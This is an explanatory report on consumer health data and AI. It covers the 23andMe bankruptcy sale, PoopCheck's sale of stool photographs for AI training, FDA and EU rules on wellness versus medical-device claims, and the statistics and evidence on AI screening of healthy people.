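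It was less clear whether 23andMe's customers had also agreed to a sale. The court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor, as consumer privacy ombudsman. In a 211-page report, he thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer understood what the company's privacy statement meant for a sale in bankruptcy. 23andMe had updated the statement 22 times since 2007. It had added the word "bankruptcy" only in June 2022, and millions of customers hadn't logged in since, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*.

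He couldn't rule out that selling the data without consent would break other laws, including state genetic privacy laws. He recommended asking customers for separate consent before the sale or, failing that, making the buyer ask before it used their data.

In *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb argued that Richards hadn't explained why a bankruptcy sale should need more consent than an ordinary merger, especially if the buyer kept 23andMe's promises. The comparison is fair, but it could equally support asking for consent in both cases, because a customer has no more control over who gets her DNA in a merger than in a bankruptcy sale.

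Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction in May with a bid of $256 million. On 9 June, a group of states, 28 by the Arizona Attorney General's count in *Attorney General Mayes Fights to Protect Arizonans' Genetic Information* (2025), went to court to object. They wanted any sale of a customer's data to require that customer's express, informed consent, according to FOX 2 Detroit's report on their filing, *States take legal action as 23andMe attempts to sell customer genetic information*. This requirement would have protected customers who never read their email, but it could also have made the data worth much less to creditors, who included victims of a 2023 data breach.

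The court reopened the bidding, and TTAM Research Institute won with $305 million. TTAM was a new nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. Many of the states accepted TTAM as the buyer, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still objected. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June, writing that it was a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense". He called selling genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers hadn't banned it.

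California argued that its genetic privacy law prohibited the transfer, and asked for a delay while it appealed. Walsh refused, partly because Californians could delete their data at any time, according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025). Two higher courts also declined to keep the sale on hold, and California dropped its appeal in August.

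TTAM accepted several conditions, which the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) lists:

- It must keep 23andMe's privacy policies and let customers permanently delete their data, with checks that deletion happens.
- Any later buyer must adopt the same privacy commitments.
- It can't share customer data with people or organisations linked to certain foreign countries.
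- It must set up a privacy advisory board and report to Missouri on request.

TTAM also agreed to follow general state privacy laws "without exception", according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026). Many of those laws exempt nonprofits such as TTAM. None of the conditions on Missouri's list covers models that 23andMe had already trained. Customers could keep their DNA data out of the sale by deleting them, but deletion would not undo any effect the data had already had on those models.

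Nearly two million people had asked 23andMe to delete their data by 10 June 2025. A year later, the organisation, now called 23andMe Research Institute, had the DNA of about 13 million users, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Is Back as Nonprofit Aiming to Reach 100 Million Users* (2026). Wojcicki said it wanted hundreds of millions of users, "particularly in an AI world".

The institute is also collecting medical records. In May, 23andMe (2026) announced that customers testing a new AI health summary could connect their records to their DNA data. They must explicitly agree to this, and they can later stop sharing the records or delete them. The institute's head of research also said that adding medical records to its research programmes at scale held "significant promise". More than 11 million people have agreed to take part in that research, many of them presumably before it could use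 their medical records.

Most of the legal action in 2026 concerned 23andMe's 2023 breach, which exposed data on 6.9 million customers. In July, the judge approved $46.75 million for the victims, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026), and 42 attorneys general announced an $18 million settlement. California, which had sued separately, agreed in October to a $6 million settlement that preserves customers' right to delete their data and have their samples destroyed. The California settlement still needed court approval when Smalley (2026) reported it in *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*.

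Customers were fairly lucky with this buyer, since the founder had reasons to keep their trust. Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) warn in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* that companies will sell genetic data again, and that existing laws don't fully protect customers.

### PoopCheck's photo collection

A company can sell its customers' data even when it isn't bankrupt. PoopCheck is an app that uses AI to analyse photographs of users' stools and give them a "daily gut health score". According to 404 Media's *Internet of Shit*, the company offered to sell the photographs to a reporter and sent a free sample. The reporter didn't buy anything, though some retellings say the company sold the reporter access to the photographs.

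The reporter had found a Reddit post advertising more than 150,000 labelled images from about 25,000 people, and wrote to the seller using a real name and email address. A man who identified himself as one of the app's founders asked what the data were for. The reporter said AI training, and received 20 photographs from four users. 404 Media mentions no contract and no check on who the reporter was.

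Each photograph came with the time, an AI's description of the stool and any blood in it, and the user's answers about meals, pain and alcohol. The files also included the user's age range, sex, height, weight and conditions such as irritable bowel syndrome. A code linked each person's photographs.

The price list is rare evidence of what labels are worth. The company asked $3,000 for 10,000 images that only an AI had checked, or 30 cents each, and $4,000 for 5,000 images that a member of its team had also reviewed, or 80 cents each. Human review therefore added 50 cents per image, more than the price of an AI-checked image. Neither price included later diagnoses, such as bowel cancer.

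The App Store page stated that the developer collected no data, and the website promised that users could "delete everything at any time". But the terms users accepted when opening an account gave the company a permanent, irrevocable right to sell their images and use them to train AI. Under those terms, deleting an account removes the user's profile but not "anonymized, aggregated, or derivative data" already in use. The FTC could well treat the contradiction as deceptive, and general terms like these wouldn't satisfy Washington State's rules on selling health data.

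Suppose a user deletes her account after the company has sold her photographs to ten developers. To get them back, the company would have to know who bought them and which code was hers, and its contracts would have to let it demand deletion. Each developer would then have to find its copies and contact anyone it had shared them with. If each of the ten had a 90% chance of deleting everything, the chance that all of them did would be

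0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

Any developer that had already trained a model would also have to retrain it or try to unlearn her photographs.

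## When the trained model makes health predictions

A scan company can get valid consent for every scan, honour every withdrawal and still build a model that makes bad predictions. Privacy law mostly governs how the company obtains and uses people's data, while medical device law governs the purposes for which it may offer the finished product and how much evidence it needs first.

### The FDA's general wellness policy

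In the United States, a product is generally a medical device if its seller intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges that intention from what the seller claims, how the product is designed and how the seller markets it. Two companies could run the same software on the same scan and face different rules if one offers to measure muscle and the other to look for cancer.

Under the FDA policy *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that are only for general wellness. General wellness includes weight, fitness, sleep and stress. A product isn't low risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or needs special safeguards, as lasers do.

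The revision lets the policy cover wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels without piercing the skin. If a product shows numbers that look like clinical ones, the company must have validated them. Its own testing can be enough, and the FDA doesn't have to check that testing before the product goes on sale. The FDA warns that coverage by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

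The policy would probably treat four possible results from a scan spa like this:

| Output | What the spa might tell a customer | Side of the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | "Your body fat is 31%." | Wellness | It concerns weight and fitness and mentions no disease |
| Change over time | "You have gained a kilo of muscle since March." | Wellness | The policy allows trends and comparisons with a baseline |
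| Disease risk | "You have an 18% chance of type 2 diabetes within five years." | Medical device | It predicts a named disease in a particular person |
| Suspected tumour | "There is a suspicious mass in your liver." | Medical device | The spa is screening for disease |

Small changes in wording can determine whether a result counts as a medical claim. A body fat figure becomes a medical claim if the spa uses it to diagnose obesity, and a trend becomes one if it tracks the growth of a spot in the liver. But the spa may tell customers that keeping a healthy weight "may help to reduce the risk of" type 2 diabetes, because that is accepted general advice.

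The spa may also suggest that a customer see a health professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or keep sending alerts to manage a condition. A company might run a tumour detector in the background and send flagged customers only this vague suggestion. The software would probably still be a medical device, since its design would show its purpose, but customers might never learn that the detector existed.

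Midjourney's scanner is an exempt medical device, in the same category as scales that estimate body fat with a small electric current. Midjourney must therefore meet requirements that don't apply to general wellness products, such as labelling rules and reporting certain corrections and recalls. If the company adds diagnosis, it will have to show that the new feature is equivalent to a device already on sale or go through a more demanding review.

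### Whoop's blood pressure feature

Whoop, a Boston company that makes a fitness band, spent a year arguing with the FDA about what counts as a wellness product. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights, which gives wearers a daily estimate based on their heart rate and blood flow during sleep. Whoop said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then checked it against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

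In July, the FDA told Whoop in a *Warning Letter* (2025) that the company was selling an unauthorised medical device. Whoop had argued that its blood pressure feature was for wellness only. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that disclaimers couldn't change this. It also objected to the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, and noted that Whoop's website advertised "medical-grade" insights.

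The FDA was especially worried about falsely low readings. Someone with high blood pressure might be reassured by a low reading from her wristband, and her doctor might then attribute a high reading at the clinic to nerves. She could go without treatment until she had a stroke.

The lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive because the agency had long relied mainly on the seller's claims to decide what counts as a device. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, pointed out that the same reasoning would turn bathroom scales into medical devices, since doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. That is a good objection to the FDA's general rule, but it doesn't address the concern about false reassurance, because a faulty scale is much less likely to hide a dangerous condition. Karow also blamed Whoop for the "medical-grade"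 wording and for selling the feature in the same top-priced plan as features the FDA had cleared.

Whoop refused to switch the feature off, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. The FDA then changed its position. Its January 2026 policy gives the example of a wristband that reports blood pressure for wellness purposes, which is acceptable if the company has validated the values. According to MedTech Dive, Whoop also changed the feature, including the boundaries on its dial, so that it wouldn't seem to classify blood pressure as a doctor would.

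The dispute ended on 17 June 2026 with the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026). The agency said it did not intend to enforce device rules against the feature "as modified". It said this decision did not extend to other Whoop products or later changes.

Whoop mostly won through a change of policy, so no court decided whether the FDA's original argument was right. The outcome helps companies that report a measurement with some use outside medicine, as blood pressure arguably has for athletes. It would be very hard for a company that reports suspected tumours to rely on it, because that information has no fitness use.

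### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives in its labels, instructions and advertising. The Regulation's list of medical purposes includes the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease, so it covers a diabetes risk score as well as a tumour detector. It doesn't cover software for lifestyle and wellbeing. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous law, that a system for recording brain activity wasn't a medical device if its maker didn't intend it for a medical purpose.

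EU device law depends on a product's intended purpose, so a spa in Paris could probably report body fat, and how it changes, without having to comply with that law. Software that informs a diagnosis belongs at least in Class IIa, which means an independent body must assess it before sale. A tumour detector would probably be in a higher class, because a missed cancer can be fatal. Device law in Great Britain also depends on the intended purpose, but the EU's AI Act doesn't apply there.

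Article 10 of the AI Act sets standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The developer must look for biases and document where the data came from, how it labelled them and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. A company that trained a tumour detector on muscle scans would have to document the scans' original purpose, but doing so wouldn't make the reuse lawful.

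These duties will cover AI medical devices that need an independent assessment, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the device industry's disappointment that it can't meet the AI requirements through device law alone, while industrial AI won an exemption in the same negotiations.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the start date for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The date for high-risk AI that isn't part of a regulated product is 2 December 2027. That group includes software that sets health insurance prices, so an insurer that bought the spa's predictions would face the earlier deadline.

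The duties might be reduced before they take effect, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the Commission may limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The amendments also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help a spa check whether its detector works worse for some ethnic groups, but it doesn't generally permit training on health data.

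### What clinical validation adds

A company usually tests a model on some of its own customers whose data it left out of training. This is a sensible start, but the test scans come from the same machines and the same kind of customer as the training scans, and are labeled the same way. Clinical validation tests whether the model works for the people who will use it and whether using it benefits them.

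To test the model's health predictions, the company freezes the model and the alarm threshold, then tests them on people it selected in advance, such as every adult scanned at three new sites in one month. If the company keeps adjusting the model after seeing the results, the test data effectively becomes training data.

The company also needs someone who doesn't know the model's prediction to decide whether each person had the disease, using evidence other than the scan. Everyone needs adequate follow-up. If only flagged customers get biopsies, the cancers the model missed stay hidden, and the model seems more sensitive than it is.

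The hardest part is showing that acting on the result helps. Menon and colleagues (2021) reported on a British trial that randomly assigned more than 200,000 women to screening for ovarian cancer or to no screening. One method, a yearly blood test with ultrasound for women with suspicious results, found 47% more cancers at the earliest stage. Yet after about 16 years, 0.6% of the women in every group had died of the disease. A company that counted only early cancers would have judged the method a success.

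Regulators don't always demand this last kind of evidence. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Even then, the company has to define a use. According to haverin, in *Midjourney’s Most Ambitious Image ‘Generation’ Yet*, the FDA authorised SoftVue, a breast scanner that uses a similar kind of ultrasound to Midjourney's, in October 2021 as an addition to mammograms for women with dense breasts. A good test for that use is much easier to design than one for a scanner that looks for anything unusual anywhere in the body.

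### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 customers have a disease. The spa's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of people without it. For every 1,000 customers, it produces

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true alarms and 995 × 0.05 = 49.75 false ones.

The share of alarms that are right is

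4.5 / (4.5 + 49.75) = 8.3%.

An alarm is informative because it raises the customer's estimated chance of having the disease from 0.5% to about 8%. But about eleven out of twelve people who get an alarm don't have the disease.

A larger share of alarms are false when the disease is rarer. Pancreatic cancer has 13 new cases a year per 100,000 people. In a group that size, the same detector would give about 12 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 430 would be right.

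The company would need a specificity of about 99.5% for half of its alarms for the first disease to be correct. It could raise the threshold so that only very suspicious scans set off an alarm, but it would then miss more real cases. A whole-body scan also looks for many diseases. If software checked ten organs separately, each with a specificity of 95%, and its errors were independent, a healthy customer would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm.

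### Evidence on scanning healthy people

Most of the evidence on whole-body screening comes from MRI. Robert and Thomas Kwee (2019) combined 12 studies of 5,373 people without symptoms and found that about 32% had a finding that was serious or needed further checks to rule out a serious problem. Geiger gives a figure of 80–97% in *Everyone Has Something*, but that includes trivial abnormalities too. Geiger also cites a review of more than 6,000 screening scans in which 91% of the findings were benign and about 1% were cancer.

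The scan may have saved the lives of some of the people with those cancers. We can't tell how many from the figures, because they don't include what would have happened to the same people without it. No randomised trial appears to have shown that whole-body screening helps healthy people live longer.

The American College of Radiology advises people at average risk against whole-body MRI because of concerns about reliability, cost and incidental findings (things nobody was looking for). AuntMinnie's *ARRS* describes a study of more than 3,000 Reddit posts about these scans. About a third supported screening and nearly half opposed it, as did 73% of the health professionals. Only 5% of the users had had such a scan, so the study is evidence of the scans' reputation more than of their medical value.

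Results for MRI may not apply to a new kind of ultrasound. Francis Deng, a radiologist quoted in Radiology Business' *AI lab Midjourney investing over $74M to launch whole-body ultrasound screening business*, argued that ultrasound won't be able to image many body parts because it can't get through bone, air and deep soft tissue. A clear scan might therefore reveal little about the lungs or brain, but a customer who had paid for a "full-body" scan could easily take it to mean that her whole body was healthy.

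### Watching a finding instead of operating

Midjourney hopes that people will watch how their scans change over time and compare them with the general population. Supporters of repeated scanning think that tracking changes could solve much of the problem of false alarms. Doctors often can't tell a harmless lump from a dangerous one on a single scan, but dangerous lumps are more likely to keep growing. If scans are cheap and use no radiation, a customer with a strange spot in her liver could come back for another scan in three months instead of having a biopsy.

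This has worked for lung cancer. In a Dutch and Belgian trial reported by de Koning and colleagues (2020), doctors rescanned people with uncertain lumps to measure how fast the lumps grew. They referred people for further tests after only 2.1% of scans, and 43.5% of those referrals led to a diagnosis of lung cancer. After ten years, screening had reduced lung cancer deaths among men by 24%.

But the people in that trial were current or former heavy smokers, and their doctors followed a precise protocol. A radiologist quoted on Astral Codex Ten replied that the benefit of finding a cancer earlier is a hypothesis researchers must test for each type of cancer. The benefit depends on whom doctors screen, how they screen them and how well treatment works at each stage. A good result from screening smokers for lung cancer doesn't show that a healthy 30-year-old should have monthly pancreas scans.

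Harmless lumps also appear and grow. Scott Alexander compares the inside of the body to the skin, where most pimples appear after birth. Someone who could see her skin only through monthly scans would keep finding new bumps and worrying about melanoma. Measurement errors can also look like rapid growth. If a round lump 10 millimetres across is later measured as 11, its volume appears to have increased by 33%.

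Many people also lack the patience to watch and wait. A customer who learns of a large mass in her brain is unlikely to accept advice to wait, and her doctor may worry about being sued if that advice is wrong. Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, argues in RSNA's *When to Respond to Incidental Findings* that many guidelines already put too much weight on the risk of missing a cancer and too little on the risk of overtreatment. Perry Pickhardt, another radiologist, adds that many chance findings in the abdomen will harm the patient only if the radiologist's response leads to unnecessary tests.

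These are strong reasons not to sell repeated scans as cancer screening yet, but not reasons to stop studying them. A company with cheap scanners could randomly assign volunteers to a fixed schedule of repeat scans or to ordinary care, then compare how many in each group had unnecessary surgery and how many died.

### How customers' follow-up choices distort the labels

A company that releases its detector will probably want to train the next version on what happened to the people it flagged. Those people choose whether to see a doctor, and their choices affect which of them get labels.

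Suppose the detector from the earlier example checks 100,000 customers, of whom 500 have the disease. It flags 450 of them, misses 50, and gives 4,975 false alarms. If half of the flagged customers see a doctor, the company learns of 225 cases. If it treats everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, the next training set will contain 225 correctly labeled cases and 275 mislabeled as healthy. Some of those labels would be corrected as people developed symptoms, but the company might have retrained the model by then.

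The customers who get checked also differ from the rest. They may have better insurance, more free time or more anxiety, so the next model could learn to spot disease mainly in people like them. This adds to the bias in who buys a scan. The company could learn most from the 50 people the first model missed, but they are the least likely to get checked. Testing a random sample of unflagged customers would be fairer but inefficient, since only about one in 2,000 of them has the disease.

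Even a correct diagnosis can be a poor training label. Screening is more likely to find slow, low-risk disease, as Davenport (2023) points out in *Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care*. A single scan is ten times as likely to find a tumour that is detectable for ten years before it causes symptoms as one that is detectable for only a year. Some of the slow tumours would never have caused trouble. In South Korea, where many healthy people had thyroid ultrasound scans, the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993, but deaths from the disease hardly changed (Ahn and colleagues, 2014).

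A model trained on diagnoses like these would get better at detecting cancers that would never have caused harm. Its measured accuracy could rise, because the pathologist would confirm that each one was cancer. Once a surgeon has removed the tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have been dangerous. The company could reduce the problem by recording why each customer saw a doctor. It could also use outcomes such as advanced cancer or death alongside diagnoses, but it would have to wait much longer for those labels.

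### Who has to act on an alarming finding

If a hospital radiologist sees a likely tumour on a scan, she reports it to the doctor who ordered the scan, and that doctor has to follow it up. A spa customer has no such doctor. American law generally ties the duty to diagnose to a doctor-patient relationship, and a spa that sells body fat measurements can argue that it never agreed to look for disease. A court might still find the spa negligent if an employee noticed an obvious mass and kept quiet. The outcome would be hard to predict and could depend on what the spa had promised.

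The position of a clinic like Neko's is clearer because a licensed provider reviews the results with the customer. The European Health Data Space's duty to report significant findings won't cover a spa that studies its own archive.

The spa can't solve this by telling everyone everything, because many of the findings may be false alarms. UK Biobank compared two ways of handling unexpected findings in the first 1,000 volunteers it scanned (Gibson and colleagues, 2017). When radiologists reviewed every scan, they found something potentially serious in 179 people, and it turned out to be serious in 21. When radiologists checked only what the scanner staff happened to notice, they found something potentially serious in 18 people, and it turned out to be serious in 5. The full review found 16 more serious conditions but caused 145 more false alarms.

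Deciding whether to tell customers about a prediction is harder when the model is run on old scans. Suppose the spa finishes its detector in 2030 and runs it on 100,000 scans from 2028. It would get about 5,400 alarms, 450 of them correct. Telling everyone flagged would send nearly 5,000 healthy people for tests, many of whom had only wanted to know how much muscle they had. But if the spa told nobody, it would withhold a warning from 450 people with a disease that might still be treatable.

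The company should decide how to handle unexpected findings before it takes the first scan. It could ask customers whether they want to hear about them, pay a doctor to check each alarm, and offer a second test before anyone mentions cancer. These steps would raise the price of a cheap scan. Without them, the customer's own doctor has to deal with an alarm from software that may be unvalidated, and the customer's insurer or the public health service usually pays for the tests.
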